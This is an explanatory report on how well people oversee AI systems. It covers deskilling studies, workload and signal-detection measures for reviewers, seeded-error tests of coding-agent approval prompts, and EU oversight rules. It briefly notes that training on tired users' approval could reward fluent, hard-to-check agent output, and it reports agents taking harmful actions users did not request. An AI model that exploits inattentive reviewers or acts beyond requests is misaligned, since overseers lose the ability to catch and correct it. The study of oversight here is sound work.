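The result depends on the checker being a substitute for skill. If experts get much more out of a checker than novices do, a better checker could make skill more valuable. The model also assumes that the organisation knows when the checker has failed. If the checker failed silently, reviewers would keep relying on it and retraining would start late.

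### The evidence from colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared this share before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had the AI, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether it was on.

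In examinations without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5. With the AI on, they found one in 25.3%. A comparison of examinations with and without AI in the same three months would therefore suggest that the AI raised detection by three points, although detection with AI was three points lower than before the centres had it. (The second difference was not statistically significant.)

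The study has serious limits. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel, so we can't tell whether they hurried. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

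Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They had the AI's help on some days and may instead have looked less carefully on the others. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to learning to expect help than to losing a skill.

A Norwegian trial gives similar evidence. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

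| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. But their trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the others may have improved simply because they were still learning.

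*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding that rests on one study or on a design open to other explanations. The label is fair. The study gives hospitals good reason to keep measuring what doctors find without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI destroys their skill.

### Practice rules in aviation and nuclear power

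Pilots have relied on automation for much longer, and Gan and Gan cite studies of their skills from 2010 to 2016. In a simulator study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who relied on automation retained their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is discouraging for reviewers, whose work is almost entirely thinking. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots and found that recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. These studies are also observational, so pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways.

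In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, citing an increase in manual handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was in a poor position to determine how often pilots did so.

Gan and Gan describe some US rules that require a minimum amount of practice. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they are going to fly. To keep an active licence, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

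These rules mostly measure practice in hours or landings, which don't show how well someone would notice a problem without help. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for people who review AI. Reviewers would check some work without the automatic checker, take regular unaided tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The organisation would base the amount of practice on how many errors reviewers need to find, so people who keep their skill easily would need less.

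### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which produce more than people can follow. Users stop looking closely and lose the knowledge they need to judge the agents' work.

Mitchell and colleagues add that users' fatigue could make the agents worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easy to approve and hard to check. They don't show that this has happened.

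The evidence for the central claim is also indirect. Much of it comes from studies of people who used AI to do a task, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Someone who carefully reviews an agent's work is still practising judgment. The claim is more convincing for people who approve most things without reading them, although they are doing very little oversight.

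The proposed remedies address several different problems:

| Problem | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Too much to review | Ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgment, group related changes, automate checks that need no judgment |
| Fatigue | Enforce breaks, divide long tasks into shifts, rotate people between tasks |
| Approving out of habit | Have reviewers record their own view first, ask what an approval assumes, plant known errors |
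| Lost skill | Have people regularly do the work without AI, retrain experts |
| Poor incentives | Choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval, drop targets for output |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these, but they don't test them, and some work against each other. If asking reviewers to record their own view first adds a minute to each item in the 60-minute example, the best possible yield falls from 6.8 to 5.5, unless it also makes them better at finding flaws. Monitoring how long reviewers take and how often they object could reveal that they have stopped paying attention, but it is also workplace surveillance, and reviewers may change their pace and objections just to look attentive.

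One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. Their reply explains why adapting may be harder but doesn't show that the effects are large, and the Norwegian trial gives the objection some support.

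Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs are necessary but won't solve the problem alone, because reading them takes the same attention and judgment that users are losing. They are right that no interface can make up for a working day that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject, though tools that make each item quicker to grasp would still let the same reviewer catch more.

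The last objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that they no longer need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the approval of inattentive users could reward the wrong behaviour. Gan and Gan's model suggests a version of the objection that is harder to answer. In the model, an organisation can save money and miss fewer errors on average by letting its reviewers' skills decline, even when it counts all the harm. Paying to maintain those skills is justified only if the organisation cares about what happens when the automatic checker fails, or if rules require that someone be able to step in.

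## Measuring effort and the quality of oversight

An organisation that relies on reviewers to step in when an automatic checker fails needs to measure whether they can do so and how much effort reviewing takes. The two measurements must be separate, because a review can feel easy when the check is simple or when the reviewer hardly does it.

### Time and reported workload

Time on task is the simplest measure of effort, and an employer can convert it directly into a cost. But, as with the doctors' editing times, a short time can be a good or a bad sign. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), a study of people who help robots recover from failures, notes that short trials with few actions can mean people failed early.

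Researchers commonly measure reported workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), the questionnaire that the emergency-department study used in a shortened form. NASA developed it in the 1980s over three years, with more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. After finishing a task, a person rates the task on six scales. The descriptions below follow the wording in *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a study of robots that help people with dementia manage their medicines. The ratings are invented to show how someone might respond after reviewing a batch of AI-drafted letters.

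| Scale | What the person rates | Rating (0–100) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How mentally demanding the task was | 80 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How physically demanding it was | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How hurried the pace was | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | How successful they were (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 30 | 1 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work for that result | 70 | 4 |
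| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | 55 | 2 |

The weights come from 15 questions, each asking which of two scales contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it. In this example, the weighted average is 66.7, while the plain average of the six ratings, called Raw TLX, is 50. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), most researchers now skip the weights, which take time to collect and have no clear benefit. But because the two averages can differ this much, scores from studies that used different versions are not comparable.

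A single total can also hide differences on individual items. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted how much effort a task would take with AI and then did it. Their average predicted and reported workloads did not differ significantly, but they had underestimated three of the five items used, including mental demand. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites Kosch and colleagues' criticism that NASA's researchers did not develop the questionnaire with human-computer interaction in mind.

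The main weakness of the NASA-TLX for oversight is that it measures how the work felt, not how well the person did it. Its performance scale makes this worse, because a reviewer who missed five errors but feels successful gets a lower workload score than one who knows they missed five.

### Usability scores

The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke developed at Digital Equipment Corporation in 1986, asks users to rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5. Favourable and unfavourable statements alternate. A favourable statement scores the answer minus 1, and an unfavourable one scores 5 minus the answer. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. For example, someone who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one scores 75.

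The SUS is quick and works for almost any product, so it suits comparisons between two versions of a review screen. It covers satisfaction and perceived ease, which are only part of usability as ISO defines it. One of its statements, about feeling very confident while using the system, can add ten points to the score. A screen that makes people confident about wrong answers would therefore score better than one that makes them hesitate. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people handled wrong advice best when using the designs they liked least.

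### Testing understanding and reliance

Asking people whether they understand a system is unreliable, so researchers often ask them to predict what it will do. For example, researchers show participants some of a lender's automated decisions, with or without explanations, and then a new application. Participants say whether the system will approve the application, or whether it would still do so if the applicant's debts were €200 higher.

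The prediction score needs to be compared with a baseline. If the system approves 90% of applications, a participant who always predicts approval is right 90% of the time without understanding anything. Researchers can avoid this by using equal numbers of approvals and refusals. Even then, a good score shows only that the person knows what the system will do, not that they can tell whether its decision is right. Prediction is most useful for oversight when people can also predict the system's mistakes. A worker who can predict that the drafting tool will miscount days when a fault runs over the end of a month knows which letters to check.

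Reliance measures record what people do with advice. They include the overreliance rate and its counterpart, the share of right outputs that people reject. Some studies also record what each person decides without advice. In the trial with eight pathologists, when the AI was wrong, they abandoned about a third of the diagnoses they had got right alone. When it was right, they stayed wrong in 41% of the readings they had got wrong alone (324 of 797). These figures are more informative than acceptance rates, but they require every person to do every case twice.

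Neither rate means much without the other. A reviewer who rejects everything has an overreliance rate of zero.

### Sensitivity and the acceptance rate

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study tasks such as watching a radar screen, combines both kinds of mistake. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as a task of the same kind. The hit rate is the share of bad cases that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that the reviewer rejects. Sensitivity is

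d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64. A reviewer who can't tell bad cases from good ones rejects both equally often and has a d′ of 0.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, and two reviewers each accept 93% of the requests. One rejects 70 at random, while the other reads the requests before deciding.

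| | Rejects at random | Reads the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests accepted | 930 | 930 |
| Harmful requests rejected, of 20 | About 1 | 18 |
| Harmless requests rejected, of 980 | About 69 | 52 |
| Hit rate | 7% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 7% | 5.3% |
| d′ | 0 | 1.28 + 1.62 = 2.9 |

(The rates for the random reviewer are long-run averages.) You can't tell the two reviewers apart by acceptance rate alone, and accuracy is hardly a better guide. The reviewer who reads makes the right decision on 94.6% of requests and the random one on about 91.3%, but someone who approved all 1,000 unread would be right 98% of the time.

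Reviewers with the same skill can also have very different acceptance rates, because they also choose how much evidence to require before rejecting something. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for the best choice. Reject a request when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one, where

β = (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

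Each cost here includes the lost benefit of a right decision. With 980 harmless and 20 harmful requests, the first fraction is 49. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2.9 should reject about 91 requests, including 18 or 19 harmful ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, β is 49, and the same reviewer should reject only about 13, of which 11 are harmful. The acceptance rate would be 91% in the first case and nearly 99% in the second.

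Anthropic has reported that Claude Code's users accept 93% of approval prompts, and in August 2026 it gave a figure of 97%. Neither figure can show whether users read the prompts. If both figures cover the same kind of prompt, the rise could mean that users pay less attention or that the agent makes fewer bad requests.

An interface can also change how much evidence people want without changing how well they judge. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that studies miss this change if they measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI. For example, two groups of investigators could name the same suspects equally often even though one group needed much less evidence to accuse someone.

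Measuring d′ takes a fair number of cases. In the example, with 20 harmful requests, the 2.9 has a standard error of about 0.4, so the true value could plausibly be from 2.1 to 3.7. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 bad cases and 100 good ones give a standard error of about 0.25 for a reviewer who catches half of the errors with 5% false alarms. Increasing the number of good cases to 400 would reduce it to 0.16. If a reviewer catches every error, d′ can't be calculated directly because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, so 20 out of 20 counts as 20.5 out of 21.

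### Planting errors

To calculate a hit rate, someone has to know which cases are bad. In ordinary work nobody knows this, which is why a reviewer is needed. Organisations can still measure the hit rate by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among cases they have verified.

The largest such test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured, and nothing harmful ran if they approved the command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or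 more prompts.

Anthropic ran the test to compare people with auto mode, an automatic check that blocks risky actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Anthropic sells the product and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, but the gap is too wide to be the result of small flaws in the test's design.

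The result for people includes a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. If the testers rejected harmless prompts about 3% of the time, as ordinary users reject prompts in general, their d′ was about 0.8, which means they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but poorly. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Testers may have become worse at recognising danger or less willing to reject anything, and only their responses to harmless prompts could distinguish between these explanations.

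*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that a test also rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors people catch. It proposes including surprising but true statements alongside the errors, so that a person who objects to everything odd loses marks. A test of approval prompts could similarly include alarming but harmless commands, such as one that deletes a temporary folder.

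Tests that use planted errors measure how well reviewers detect only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test without omissions would have made the systems look better. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

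Gan and Gan suggest using the same cases to test reviewers with their automatic checker, reviewers without it, and the checker alone. If the reviewers and the checker have independent evidence and the reviewers use all of it, the square of their combined d′ equals the sum of the squares of their separate d′ values. Reviewers with a d′ of 1.6 and a checker with 2.5 should together reach √(1.6² + 2.5²), or about 3.0. If they reach only 2.5, the reviewers are adding nothing. They may be deferring to the checker, or noticing only what it also flags. Repeating the checker-only test on recent work would show whether the checker has become worse.

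### An experiment on feeling, acting and succeeding

People can believe they are overseeing a system, and take visible steps to oversee it, without catching its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, measured by ratings out of 5. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the flaw.

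The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom hadn't noticed they had stopped checking until something went wrong. Then 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. They could hand in the code once it passed automatic checks, which they knew covered only basic functions.

| Agent's code | Automatic checks | How people could find the flaw |
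|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passed | There was none |
| Silently flawed | Passed | By reading the code, thinking about the requirements or writing a suitable test |
| Visibly failing | Failed | From a comment beside the failed check |

Everyone encountered each kind once in the first three tasks and once in the last three, and saw their results in between. They resolved the silent flaw in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Beginners resolved 17% of silent flaws, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

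People's confidence was almost useless as a sign of whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the tasks where people missed the silent flaw, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved the flaw and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their results did not make their confidence in the second round noticeably more accurate.

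Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks. Sixteen people resolved one silent flaw and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. The ratings came after each task, so finding a flaw may also have made people feel thorough.

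Nor did activity guarantee success. The researchers traced how far people got in the 71 tasks with silent flaws:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognised the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more flaws in other ways. General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, accounted for the largest share of missed flaws. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. The supplied example would not necessarily show this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, people had evidence of the flaw in front of them but did not understand what it meant.

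People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent flaw and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the difference doesn't show that people would have resolved the flaws they missed if they had spent five more minutes. On tasks where they resolved the flaw, people spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, which a system that counts clicks and keystrokes would record as inactivity.

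Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart and breathing. On average, their eyes came to rest fewer times per minute in tasks where they resolved the flaw, but among the 16 people who resolved one flaw and missed the other, the difference was reversed. The watch's measurements did not reliably differ between resolved and missed flaws, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. An employer who used such equipment to check whether reviewers were paying attention would learn very little and would considerably invade the reviewers' privacy.

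The rise from 27.8% to 51.4% is encouraging, but it is again only a hit rate. The study does not report how often people suspected or altered correct code, so greater suspicion could explain part of the gain. One participant said that a failure in the first round made them expect a trap. Better checking probably explains some of the gain too, since people recognised the flaw more often in the second round even though they were no more likely to do extra checks.

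A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent flaws that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

### How much review a system needs

Measures of reviewers leave out a property of the AI system that affects their workload just as much, which is how well it identifies its own doubtful answers. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure this as the share of cases that people must review for the whole process to reach a set reliability. The method, from the company Scale AI, accepts an answer when the system's stated confidence is above a threshold and sends it to a person otherwise. Then

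reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review.

They tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Half of the cases served to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. The target was 76% reliability. Two systems with nearly equal accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

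| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of answers accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The third row is calculated from the others using the formula. In 1,000 cases, a hospital using Sonnet 5 would have 96 fewer to review. If each took ten minutes, that would save 16 hours. The systems answered about equally well, but Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

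The estimated reliability is well above 76% because Chatrath and colleagues required strong statistical evidence that each system met the target, and added a safety margin when choosing thresholds. As a result, comparisons at a single target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were correct. Yet Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

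The more serious limit is that no people reviewed the cases, so the calculation assumes that they would get 90% of the cases they receive right. If they got 70% right, the estimates would fall to 75.0% for GPT-5.4 and 79.7% for Sonnet 5, and only Sonnet 5 would still meet the target. Assuming 90% may be optimistic, because people receive the cases the AI is least sure about, and they often find the same cases hard, as the pathologists did. A hospital would need to measure its own reviewers' accuracy on the cases it planned to send them, for example with seeded errors.

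### From the laboratory to work

Hit rates in experiments poorly predict hit rates at work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the agent's code was flawed in four of the six tasks. If only one item in a hundred were flawed, research on rare targets suggests that people would search less and miss more. But a participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work mattered, so people may do better at work. They may also know the software well, though it will be far larger than a single function.

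The choice of flaws matters at least as much. People resolved the refund error in 75% of tasks. Another flaw merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended, and people resolved it in 8% of tasks. A study that used only one of these flaws would have reached a very different conclusion about human oversight.

Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to real work than the rates themselves. People feel confident even when they have missed flaws, regardless of how many flaws there are, and this probably happens outside laboratories too. The decline over a long series of prompts could plausibly occur at work for the same reason, though the testers in Anthropic's study weren't risking their own files.

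Records of real work avoid these problems but have others. Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The study also relied on an AI model to judge harm.

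### The cost and ethics of planting errors in real work

Planting errors in a reviewer's ordinary queue comes closest to measuring oversight as it happens, but it takes a lot of time and work. If a reviewer checks 60 items a day, at five minutes each, and one in 50 is planted, collecting 100 planted errors takes 5,000 items, or about 83 working days. The reviewer spends more than eight hours of that time on planted items. Someone also has to write believable errors and verify the good cases. Pooling ten reviewers gives a result for the team in under two weeks, but not for any one reviewer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes the same difficulty for regulators, who can choose simple checklists that may not work or tests that take a lot of resources.

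Planting errors to test reviewers can also change how hard they search. If 1% of items are naturally wrong and the organisation plants errors in another 1%, reviewers meet twice as many errors as before and may search harder. This is useful if the planting continues, but if it stops after the test, the result will overstate how well reviewers normally catch errors.

The most serious risk is that a planted error ends up in real use. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the text on the screen. A firm that plants a wrong sum in a letter to a tenant needs a separate step that stops the letter from going out, whatever the reviewer decides, and that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In a hospital, it is safer to plant errors in copies of old records than in those of current patients, whose doctors might act on the errors. Reviewing planted cases also takes time from real ones, which is hard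 to justify in an overstretched emergency department.

Reviewers also deserve fair treatment. The test fails if they know which items are planted, but an employer can still announce that planted errors will appear, reveal each one soon after the decision, and explain what would have exposed it. This also gives reviewers feedback that they rarely get from ordinary work. Using the results to discipline individuals is much harder to defend, because a reviewer who catches seven of ten planted errors could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

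## What laws and standards require to be tested

An employer can plant errors to find out how many its reviewers miss, but EU law does not clearly require this. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems but largely leaves open how to test whether that oversight works. With some exceptions, a system is high-risk if it is meant for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or education. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

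### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the European Commission's current text, Articles 13 and 14 bind the provider, and Articles 26 and 86 bind the deployer.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the output clear enough for the deployer to interpret, and supply instructions covering accuracy, limits, known risks and oversight measures |
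| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain to a person affected by a decision what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were |

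Under the EU AI Act, when a firm buys a system that ranks job applicants, the provider has to make the rankings interpretable and give recruiters a way to overrule them. The firm chooses and trains the recruiters and decides how many applications each of them handles. A recruiter with 200 applications in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. The "necessary support" required by Article 26 could well include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that firms tend to offer an organisation chart as evidence of oversight. Such a chart can identify the reviewer, but it doesn't show whether that person would notice a mistake.

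Under Article 13, the instructions must state the accuracy that the provider has tested and validated. None of the four articles requires a similar figure for the people overseeing the system. The provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures, as VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) points out, but Article 14 prescribes no method for that assessment. The provider of the hiring system could therefore know how accurate its rankings are without knowing how often recruiters overrule the bad ones.

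For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. If each of them wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, 9% of false matches get through. If both are misled by the same resemblance, the second check helps much less. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

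The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only Annex III systems and, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes, excludes safety components in critical infrastructure such as the water supply. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, has published an argument that Article 86 may therefore add little to the right in EU data protection law, which the Court of Justice ruled on in CK's credit case.

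Article 86 should matter most when a person makes the decision with an AI's help, because the data protection right concerns automated decisions. Whether a decision counts as automated depends on what the reviewer does in practice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the Court treats a decision as automated if it rests decisively on the system's output, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier think a firm can therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions.

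### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment, postponed most of these duties shortly before they were due to start. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Articles 13, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the later date applies to medical devices.

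*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on that wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. It is less clear how useful the right is before December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

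### The draft European standard

Standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act lacks. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3:2026. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on the draft, describes it as mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body, gives the draft's table of contents, where several headings concern problems that reviewers are known to have.

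| Heading in the draft | An example of the problem |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to take back control of an automated car |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | A bank has 200 milliseconds to judge a card payment |
| Overload and conflict | Checking sixty letters at 8 minutes each takes a whole working day |
| Testing for automation bias | In Anthropic's test, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command |

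The draft also has separate clauses on continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review.

The table of contents lists a clause called "Testing for automation bias", but the heading doesn't show whether the test has to involve real reviewers, how many errors they must catch or what happens if they miss too many. The clause must be short, because it and the clauses before and after it all start on page 21. Half a page would be enough to set a demanding test, but not to explain how to run one in a hospital, a bank and a recruitment office.

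Comments on the draft may not improve the first edition. The public enquiry in Germany ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) have decided to speed up their delayed AI standards by skipping the final vote when the enquiry has a positive result. In that case, they leave comments for the next version. If the oversight draft follows this route, a weak testing clause could go into use even after reviewers pointed out its faults.

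### Spain's "forced error" mode

A non-binding guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) suggests that high-risk systems include a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The provider would build the mode to work only in test environments. The deployer would run it before release and as a training exercise, then analyse how people responded.

In one of the guideline's examples, an AI system proposes insulin doses and a doctor validates each one. In forced-error mode, it proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another example, a system proposes an amount of public aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and an official has to correct it.

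This test with seeded errors divides the work sensibly between the two parties. But AESIA does not specify how many errors to seed, how to count false alarms or what score is good enough. The number of errors matters because a doctor who notices only half of all wrong doses has an even chance of catching a single seeded error, but less than one chance in a thousand of catching all ten if ten are seeded. The guideline's list of suggested documents includes a manual describing the forced-error mode but no record of the reviewers' results, so a deployer could complete all the suggested paperwork without recording that its doctors had failed.

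AESIA also recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when there are many. A forced-error test with a dozen proposals in a quiet room would not show how well a doctor checks the 200th proposal of the day.

### Checklists or experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance with the oversight rules. An auditor can go through a list of conditions, or researchers can watch real reviewers at work and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct decisions accurately.

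| | Checklist | Experiment with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Has the reviewer been told about automation bias? | Does the reviewer reject wrong outputs? |
| Cost | Low, and auditors already work this way | High, and needs people trained in psychology or user research |
| Main weakness | Every item can be true while reviewers miss most errors | Results from one workplace may not apply to another |
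| Further difficulty | Nobody can list every relevant condition | One study may not settle the matter |

An approval prompt for a coding agent would do well on a checklist because it shows the command and lets the user stop the action by refusing. Anthropic's test showed that doing well on such a checklist can mean little.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but it would miss cases where the checklist gives a clear but wrong answer. Possible harm is a better reason to run an experiment than an unclear checklist result. A system that proposes insulin doses needs a test with doctors even if its paperwork looks good, but a checklist may be enough for a system whose errors are easy to reverse.

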